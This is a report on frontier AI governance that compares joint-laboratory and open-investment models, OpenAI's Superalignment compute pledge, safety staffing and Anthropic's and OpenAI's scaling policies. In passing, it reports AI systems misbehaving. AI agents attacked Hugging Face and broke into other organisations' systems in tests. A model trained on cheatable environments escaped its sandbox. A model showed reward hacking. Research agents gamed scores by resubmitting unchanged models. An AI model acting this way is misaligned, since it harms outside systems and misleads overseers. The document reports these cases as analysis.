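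In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his company might change its plan of going straight for superintelligence, because superintelligence could take a long time or because it is valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. He said that he now cares more about releasing AI in steps, and that he would expect a gradual release even if the company kept to its plan. Gradual release makes the plan safer in one way, but it could also bring the customers and launch dates that the company was founded to avoid. Releasing a weaker model free to a limited group might get some of the benefit without creating a business that depends on it.

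Users can't find every fault. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a model may behave well in public only because it is too weak to do much harm. If a model is very dangerous, waiting for its release to reveal its faults would be too late. Scher and colleagues want developers to stop before they train a dangerous system, because once it exists, someone also has to control how it is used.

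A laboratory without products also avoids most of the checks described so far, which apply around the time of a release. If Safe Superintelligence released only its final system, it would face such checks once, after the system existed and investors had waited years for it. Checks during training and internal deployment would matter much more.

### Two models for a joint laboratory

If governments paid for a laboratory, it wouldn't need customers or investors. Proposals for such a laboratory often start from CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva that runs the Large Hadron Collider. In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed a different template for AGI: Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network. This table compares both with Bostrom's model. Bostrom finds more problems with the other two, which isn't surprising because he is arguing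 for his own.

| | Like CERN | Like Intelsat | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Governments, either Western allies or a wider group | Governments, as shareholders | Anyone who can buy shares, including foreign governments |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Member governments, which expect a financial return | Mostly private investors, pension funds and state investment funds |
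| Who votes? | Member governments (at CERN, one vote each) | Members, roughly in proportion to investment and use | Shareholders, with more votes for some classes of share |
| Where are the computers? | For the treaty to decide | For the treaty to decide | Partly spread across several countries |
| Who can halt work? | Presumably the members' council | Presumably the members, by weighted vote | The company or the host government, and possibly a group of foreign governments |

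The voting rule strongly affects how easily members can halt training. Suppose that the United States has 40 percent of the votes in a laboratory governed like Intelsat, and that major decisions need two thirds. If the laboratory must win a vote before it trains a stronger model, the United States can stop it alone, and so can any other group with more than a third of the votes. If training continues until members vote to halt it, the United States can block the halt alone. A cautious treaty would therefore stop training unless members vote to continue.

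Some Intelsat decisions needed a supermajority, and one of its two governing bodies gave each country a single vote regardless of investment. The United States dominated at first, and other members gained power over time. An AI laboratory might not have time for such a gradual transfer, because the most important decisions could come while one country still dominated.

The location of the computers also matters, because a host government could seize them or cut off their power. Spreading them across members would make this harder but would also give spies more sites to target.

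### Objections to a joint laboratory

Bostrom's main practical objection is that a joint laboratory would take too long to set up. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, raise an enormous amount of money and create an organisation with little precedent. Existing companies would probably resist it, although a laboratory modelled on Intelsat could offer them contracts. Once running, it might still work more slowly than those companies.

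Security is another problem, because a stolen AI model could be dangerous before anyone had made it safe. Physicists at CERN don't have to worry much about theft of their discoveries. Bostrom thinks protecting a model would be daunting even for a group of allies, and harder with staff from all over the world.

A joint laboratory could also concentrate power. Giving several governments a vote is some protection against this, but secrecy weakens that protection. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Even Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. A joint laboratory with similar secrecy might formally answer to its members' parliaments while telling them very little.

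The hardest objection to answer is that the race could continue. Intelsat didn't prevent the Soviet Union and its allies from building a rival network, Intersputnik. A joint AI laboratory would likewise be one more competitor unless countries also agreed to shut down their own projects. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A laboratory run by Western allies would presumably have about as long before a competitor caught up if it paused.

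Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until it is safe. They reject a joint project as an immediate solution because its scientists wouldn't know how to align superintelligence either. They propose that the United States and China first lead a worldwide halt. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, required. Groups of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to be kept in monitored facilities. Possible conditions for lifting the halt include a globally monitored AI project and years of success in alignment research.

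This order makes sense because it deals with rivals before the joint laboratory starts work. But it depends on an agreement that Scher and colleagues admit has no political support yet, so the agreement is even harder to arrange than the laboratory. Bostrom accepts that a joint laboratory has one advantage here, since China might be more willing to give up its own projects for a shared one than for an American company.

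### Open global investment

Bostrom's model could begin quickly because it would start from companies much like today's. People and governments everywhere, including those of America's rivals, could buy shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The board would meet more often than usual and have extra means of internal oversight. The host government could block unsafe products or halt work on stronger models until the company met the government's standards. The government would also promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes.

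A rival country with a stake in the leading company might have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom expects only a modest effect, since a country such as China would still fear losing access to military technology. He also thinks established property law is more reliable than an institution invented for the purpose.

Bostrom suggests a technical safeguard to make the promise to foreign investors more credible. For example, nine countries could each hold a secret key and use it to send regular signals to the company's data centres. The computers would run only while at least four signals arrived, so at least six countries would have to withhold their signals to shut them down. Bostrom designed this to stop the United States from seizing the company, but countries could also use it to force a halt on safety grounds or to demand money.

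A major weakness is that ownership can spread without control spreading too. In Bostrom's example, Class A, B and C shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the company issued a million Class A shares, 100,000 Class B and 2,000 Class C, the Class C holders would own less than 0.2 percent of the shares but cast half the votes. Bostrom says voting rights should ideally be widely distributed, but he also suggests giving Class C shares to founders and other key parties.

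His argument about fairness uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, so he concludes that his model is less unequal. The comparison is reasonable for profits, but votes would be much more concentrated than shares if founders held most of Class C. People too poor to invest would also have little say, unless governments or charities bought shares for them.

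Anthropic's listing brought the industry closer to Bostrom's model and has the same gap, since the public can now share in the company's profits but has little control over it. That limited control may be good for safety if shareholders mainly want returns, but the listing does little to give people outside the company a say in how it handles risks they share.

Another objection is that wide ownership could make it harder to halt development. Bostrom wants influential people to hold shares so that they will oppose nationalisation. The same people would have a reason to oppose a two-year pause, which could cost them as much as a confiscatory tax. A government that had promised to respect their property might also hesitate to order one. The promise would be safer if the government made explicit that a halt on safety grounds doesn't count as confiscation.

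However, an investor who owned shares in every leading company wouldn't mind much which of them won, so would have a low *e* in the race model. Such investors might even prefer all the companies to slow down together. They would need enough votes to act on this preference, and competition law might make it risky to coordinate rivals.

Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If there are several, a company that holds back a harmful product may only leave the market to another. If there is one, governments could help it buy its competitors and limit everyone else's access to chips, giving it a long enough lead to pause. But one board and one host government would then hold enormous power. Bostrom answers that either could refuse to go ahead, whereas a nationalised project would need only the government's approval. This protects the public if the two disagree about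 a danger, but not if both want to go faster. Bostrom also concedes that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI advances quickly, and suggests placing officials inside the company or creating a board to monitor it continuously.

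## Computing power and staff reserved for safety

A laboratory that sells products can still try to protect its safety research from commercial pressure by reserving computing power and staff for it. In 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind, but it disbanded the main team involved less than a year later.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, would lead it, and they hoped to solve the problem within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power ("compute") to scale up its work. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.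 Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the pledge doesn't cover chips it acquired later. The South China Morning Post left "to date" out of its summary, which made the pledge sound like a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would have over the four years.

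According to a source cited in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

As an illustration, suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total capacity then tripled every year. This isn't an estimate of OpenAI's growth, but tripling isn't far-fetched, since Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling annually.

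| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| A fifth of the total, every year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Share of the total this represents | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| A fifth of the 2023 amount, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

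The reading that a casual reader might take away gives safety 40 times as much computing power as the narrowest one.

OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not just to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could count the computing power they used for this work towards the promised 20 percent.

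### How the team ended

OpenAI divided its computing power among teams every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that the team never received anything close to a fifth of the 2023 amount and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused its flex requests. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

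Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. If these sources are right, the team's chips depended on one executive's standing with his colleagues. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would mean the pledge was weak even when a co-founder and director of OpenAI was there to defend it.

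Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that the company had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose with each new model. They wanted to emphasise testing models in development much more than theorising about how to make future models safe. This is reasonable, since researchers can learn a great deal from real models, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that current ones already need better containment. But OpenAI had reserved the computing power for a problem it expected later models to cause, and tests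 of the next product don't necessarily help with that.

It's harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing their shares under agreements that restricted what departing employees could say, but they agreed on the main point, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. However, the promise covers four years, until July 2027, so a team that got 1 or 2 percent in its first year would still have been on schedule if most of the share was due in the fourth. The promise therefore offers little protection before its last year, because nobody can show until then that it has been broken.

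### Safety teams and departures since 2024

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. In 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry, who had set up its Preparedness team, to a different research role, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. That September Altman announced a new team to promote the company's mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that by early 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team, reassigned its seven members and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

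Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The news came within days of the attack on Hugging Face. Achiam also left that summer, as did Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year at the company.

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and spread its work across other teams, which the company called streamlining before its stock-market listing. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and said that the research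 leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. If the denial is right, *OpenAI Report Card* is wrong to list Preparedness as dissolved.

Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation, with specialists now grouped by subject under one head. What the change is called matters less than whether somebody still compares risks across subjects and can take a warning to the board.

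Departures are also an imprecise guide to how seriously a company takes safety. OpenAI's chief revenue officer left that August after less than a year, which doesn't show that the company had lost interest in revenue. Merging safety with research may also give safety staff more influence, because they would work alongside the people who train the models. But a promise made to a team can lapse when the team is dissolved. Once OpenAI had reassigned the Superalignment researchers, no group inside the company had an obvious claim to the promised 20 percent.

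### A minimum share for safety

Bengio and colleagues made a more general proposal, asking major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They first made the proposal in October 2023, and *Science* published the final paper on May 20, 2024.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 paper, argues that laboratories can make models more capable by using more computing power to train bigger ones, but that most safety problems need their own research because they won't disappear as models improve. The paper estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. That figure covers the whole field, so it doesn't show what share any one company spends on safety.

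A spending floor requires a definition of safety spending, and the proposed one is broad. It covers interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to make AI honest and easier to oversee, as well as reducing bias, making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. Some of this work also makes a product more attractive to customers. For example, a company might spend $10 billion on research and development, including $500 million on alignment. If it also counted $1.2 billion of work on reliability, $1 billion on security and $700 million on content filters, its safety share would rise from 5 to 34 percent without it hiring another researcher.

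The company also has to decide whether the third is a share of its research computing or of all its computing power. Gan's racing laboratory gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety and 50 percent to building stronger models, so safety's share of research is 5/55, or about 9 percent. Raising that share to a third would take about 18 percent of the laboratory's total computing power. A third of the total would be about 33 percent, nearly twice as much.

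Some safety costs never appear in a safety budget. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview in February 2026 because the model showed signs of "reward hacking", or earning rewards in training without doing the task properly. Discarding the training was expensive and clearly done for safety, but an accountant would probably record it as part of the cost of the model.

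Another objection is that laboratories may not have enough good researchers to spend a third of their budgets well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in the Anthropic study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting ideas than people to pursue them. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had people and ideas but not enough chips. A useful floor would probably cover computing power separately from money, fix the amount for each year and list the work that counts towards it. An auditor could then check whether the company had complied, which nobody could do with the 2023 pledge.

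### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic has disclosed that it reassigned staff, rather than disclosing a share of its budget. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences. This effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

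The company didn't disclose any of this until August 31. The reallocation was temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the reallocation as if it were still under way.

Anthropic gave up new features for this effort, which is a real commercial sacrifice. The effort reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights, for example, and set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. However, customers pay for reliability and privacy, and much of the security work protects Anthropic's own property. The effort also overlooked tests of the models, especially those that outside contractors ran, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

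In a change more directly about alignment, Anthropic also froze its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month that April while staff repaired them. They found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. To see what difference such flaws make, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that let it cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment suggests that the repairs were worth the staff's time, although Anthropic was judging its own work.

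### The OpenAI Foundation's grants

A laboratory can also point to safety spending by a related charity. The OpenAI Foundation has an AI resilience programme led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. In March 2026 the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, but that sum also has to cover medical research, help with the economic effects of AI, and support for communities. Not For Private Gain objects that this is less than 1 percent of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, by then worth about $200 billion, whereas the law would require an ordinary private foundation to pay out 5 percent. That would be about $10 billion. However, the Foundation's wealth is mostly shares, and selling them quickly would reduce its stake in the company it oversees.

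Bengio and colleagues' definition of safety spending includes resilience, and helping society withstand AI-enabled attacks is useful whichever laboratory's model is responsible. But this spending doesn't give OpenAI's own safety researchers any more chips. The coalition also worries that the Foundation will pay for things the company would otherwise have funded. It cites a programme to help American workers adapt to AI, to which the Foundation contributed while Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to use company money.

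### Automated alignment researchers

In 2023 OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. Leike now works on the same idea at Anthropic, where researchers tested an early version in 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to mitigate ten kinds of misbehaviour.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
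|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
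| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the way a goal is measured |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one failure at a time:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others each chose a method for retraining a small model and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results.
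3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agent shared its result with the other four and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each method was scored on the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that raised a model's result on a test from 60 to 90 percent would have closed three quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from several tests with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the result on even one test scored zero overall.

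The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent, but the figure for people is an average over six researchers. The agents' method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

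Another test was closer to a laboratory's real work. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's result is impressive, but it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced both scores, and that audit covered only the ten failures.

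Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a monitor might miss more cheating by a stronger model.

The study's main limitation is that every failure in it already had a test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that much alignment research has no clear measure of success, and that automated researchers could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. The first version of their study had "Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures" in its title, but the later version limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures.

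### Counting people or chips

If these results hold up more widely, the size of a safety team will be a worse guide to how much research it can do. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, or about $4 an hour each, excluding the chips used for training. One person working for eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. A laboratory with 20 safety researchers and plenty of chips could then test more ideas than one with 200 researchers and few chips. Computing power would be the better measure, so a vague pledge like OpenAI's would harm safety more than it did in 2023.

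Automation also speeds up work on stronger models, and may speed it up more than safety work. Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be easier to get for capabilities than for alignment, because some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Safety work would therefore fall behind even if an organisation gave both kinds of work the same number of agents.

People would still have to find failures that nobody has a test for and decide whether an agent's convincing argument is correct. This work grows with the number of agents, since no one can personally rerun 1,601 experiments. To let outsiders judge its effort, a company could publish the share of its computing power used for safety each year and the number of people who check the agents' work.

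## Written promises to stop

Chips and staff help safety research keep pace with stronger models, but a laboratory also needs a plan in case safety falls behind. Anthropic published the first such plan in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's original plan included a promise to stop, which it withdrew in February 2026. That summer Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work anyway, mostly because something had gone wrong.

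### From a test to a decision

Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons shows how a framework works in practice:

1. The company describes the danger in advance. The capability threshold is a model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that causes catastrophic damage.
2. Staff test the model. Quick tests check what it knows about biology, and slower trials take place in a real biology laboratory.
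3. The company judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.
4. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection for the model weights.
5. Senior managers decide whether to go ahead.

The hardest part has been judging whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. A large laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models tend to appear before such studies finish. When the evidence has been unclear in this way, Anthropic has added the safeguards as a precaution.

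The managers who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still halt a release.

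### Anthropic's pledge of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of its policy on the American government's safety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), meaning it showed only early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of the tasks in a test of whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

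The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for their level. It also promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that it would never reach a level it hadn't planned for.

Anthropic didn't originally let rivals' behaviour lower this standard. It explained in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models wouldn't make such a risk from its own models acceptable. The exception was an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it.

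Anthropic loosened the policy several times before it withdrew the pledge. In October 2024 it widened the exception to let it lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to press the American government to act. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level in advance. Two months later, in the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around its filters. This is plausible, but a company can meet a rule more easily if it can narrow the rule just before it applies.

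Anthropic says that the pledge pushed its staff to develop better filters and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements and considers the burden reasonable, so it apparently never had to choose between stopping and breaking the pledge.

### The new condition

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but some stronger ones that it had previously required of itself, such as protecting model weights from governments' spies, are now recommendations for the industry.

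An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out what remains of the promise to stop. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This table compares that case with others.

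| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | A strong argument for safety, and delay until it can make one or loses its lead |
| Every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily any delay |
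| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No delay |

The last row is the situation that people worried about a race fear most.

The threshold for "highly capable" is also very high. Under the July 2026 wording, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The alternative test is whether AI progress has become twice as fast, probably because AI is doing the research. If a normal year's progress were worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would be worth an 81-fold increase. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate research wouldn't trigger either promise to delay. Anthropic would still have to apply the safeguards it has promised unconditionally, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it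 couldn't apply them.

Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and can't show that the model won't sabotage the training of its successor. Anthropic has to wait if its nearest competitor is two years behind, but if a competitor with poor safeguards is three months behind, Anthropic may carry on, provided it explains why in a Risk Report, a public assessment of its models' dangers that it issues every three to six months.

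In this second case, where Anthropic's decision depends largely on the argument that rivals' models make its own risk less important, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This gives the trust a direct vote, which its power to elect directors does not. However, the executives who prepare the report probably decide how much that argument matters. The board also needs only to consult the trust before changing the policy.

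The race model of Armstrong and colleagues helps explain both versions. The 2023 pledge bound only one competitor, so the model predicts that a leader would want to abandon it. The new policy requires the most caution when Anthropic has a large lead, which is when caution puts it at the least disadvantage. The promise could still be useful, because a company with a large lead might be tempted to extend that lead rather than use it to improve safety.

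### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic mainly makes the familiar argument against slowing down alone, and adds that a laboratory that fell behind would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. The company also expected that clear thresholds would help persuade governments to act, but its test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company may be unable to implement some of the safeguards that Anthropic had expected to need at higher levels. RAND, a research institute, considers security against the most capable governments "currently not possible".

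The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with the much higher one for highly capable models. A critic could find the timing convenient. However, Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, despite concluding that the rules didn't require one.

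Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. The company had encouraged them to take the pledge seriously. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the policy as something the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable part. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter there replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky answered that his own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses, and that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation.

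Both of them may be right about what they heard or wrote. The commenter's stronger point is that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The 2023 policy included a procedure for changing it, so people who relied on the pledge were relying on Anthropic's leaders not to use that procedure when pausing became expensive.

Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also ran the 2023 survey of experts. They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three things Anthropic could have done: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, because using the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its own models added. They had also never thought a pause very likely.

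Their case for honesty is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little in return. They suggest that it could have guaranteed a minimum of staff or money for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level. Neither would have left it far behind its rivals. A pause would also have shown governments that the company believed its warnings, which reporting a high risk and then releasing the model can't do. And Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it feared a situation in which one company pauses while careless rivals press on, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

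### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months.

- **Version 3.1** (April 2) made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The company now says that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.
- **Version 3.2** (April 29) let the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it a veto over the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly, so the trustees depend less on the directors they elect for information.
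- **Version 3.3** (May 26) redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
- **Version 3.4** (July 8) was still the latest in August. It narrowed the group of employees who must receive the complete Risk Report from everyone with normal clearance to at least 200 people. Others get a version with a few details removed.

The last revision also changed the test for a highly capable model. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but obstacles kept overall progress at its usual pace, unless its models could also replace its researchers. The company reasons that the threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. But this makes the trigger for a delay depend on a guess about how fast AI would have advanced for other reasons.

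### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do great damage before any customer uses it.

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for reducing risk. But it also allowed OpenAI to "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection, as reported in *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. These conditions limit how far its standards can fall in one step, but they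 don't stop several companies from each relaxing their standards a little in response to the others.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version and lists what it omits or weakens.

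| Subject | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches Critical capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such rule |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with outsiders to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses dangers, thresholds and safeguards | No such responsibility |
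| Models in internal deployment | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI promises to stop development only in the document that is harder to enforce. It can face legal penalties for breaking the other document, its new framework, so it has a reason to keep that one narrow. OpenAI can follow both at once, and the weaker framework doesn't prove that it plans to abandon the promise to stop.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

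OpenAI had not written down any safeguards for Critical models, but planned to add them before a model reached that level. In 2025, a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't yet worked out its response. OpenAI also intended to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 the framework was 17 months old and still didn't mention the Foundation's power to halt a release.

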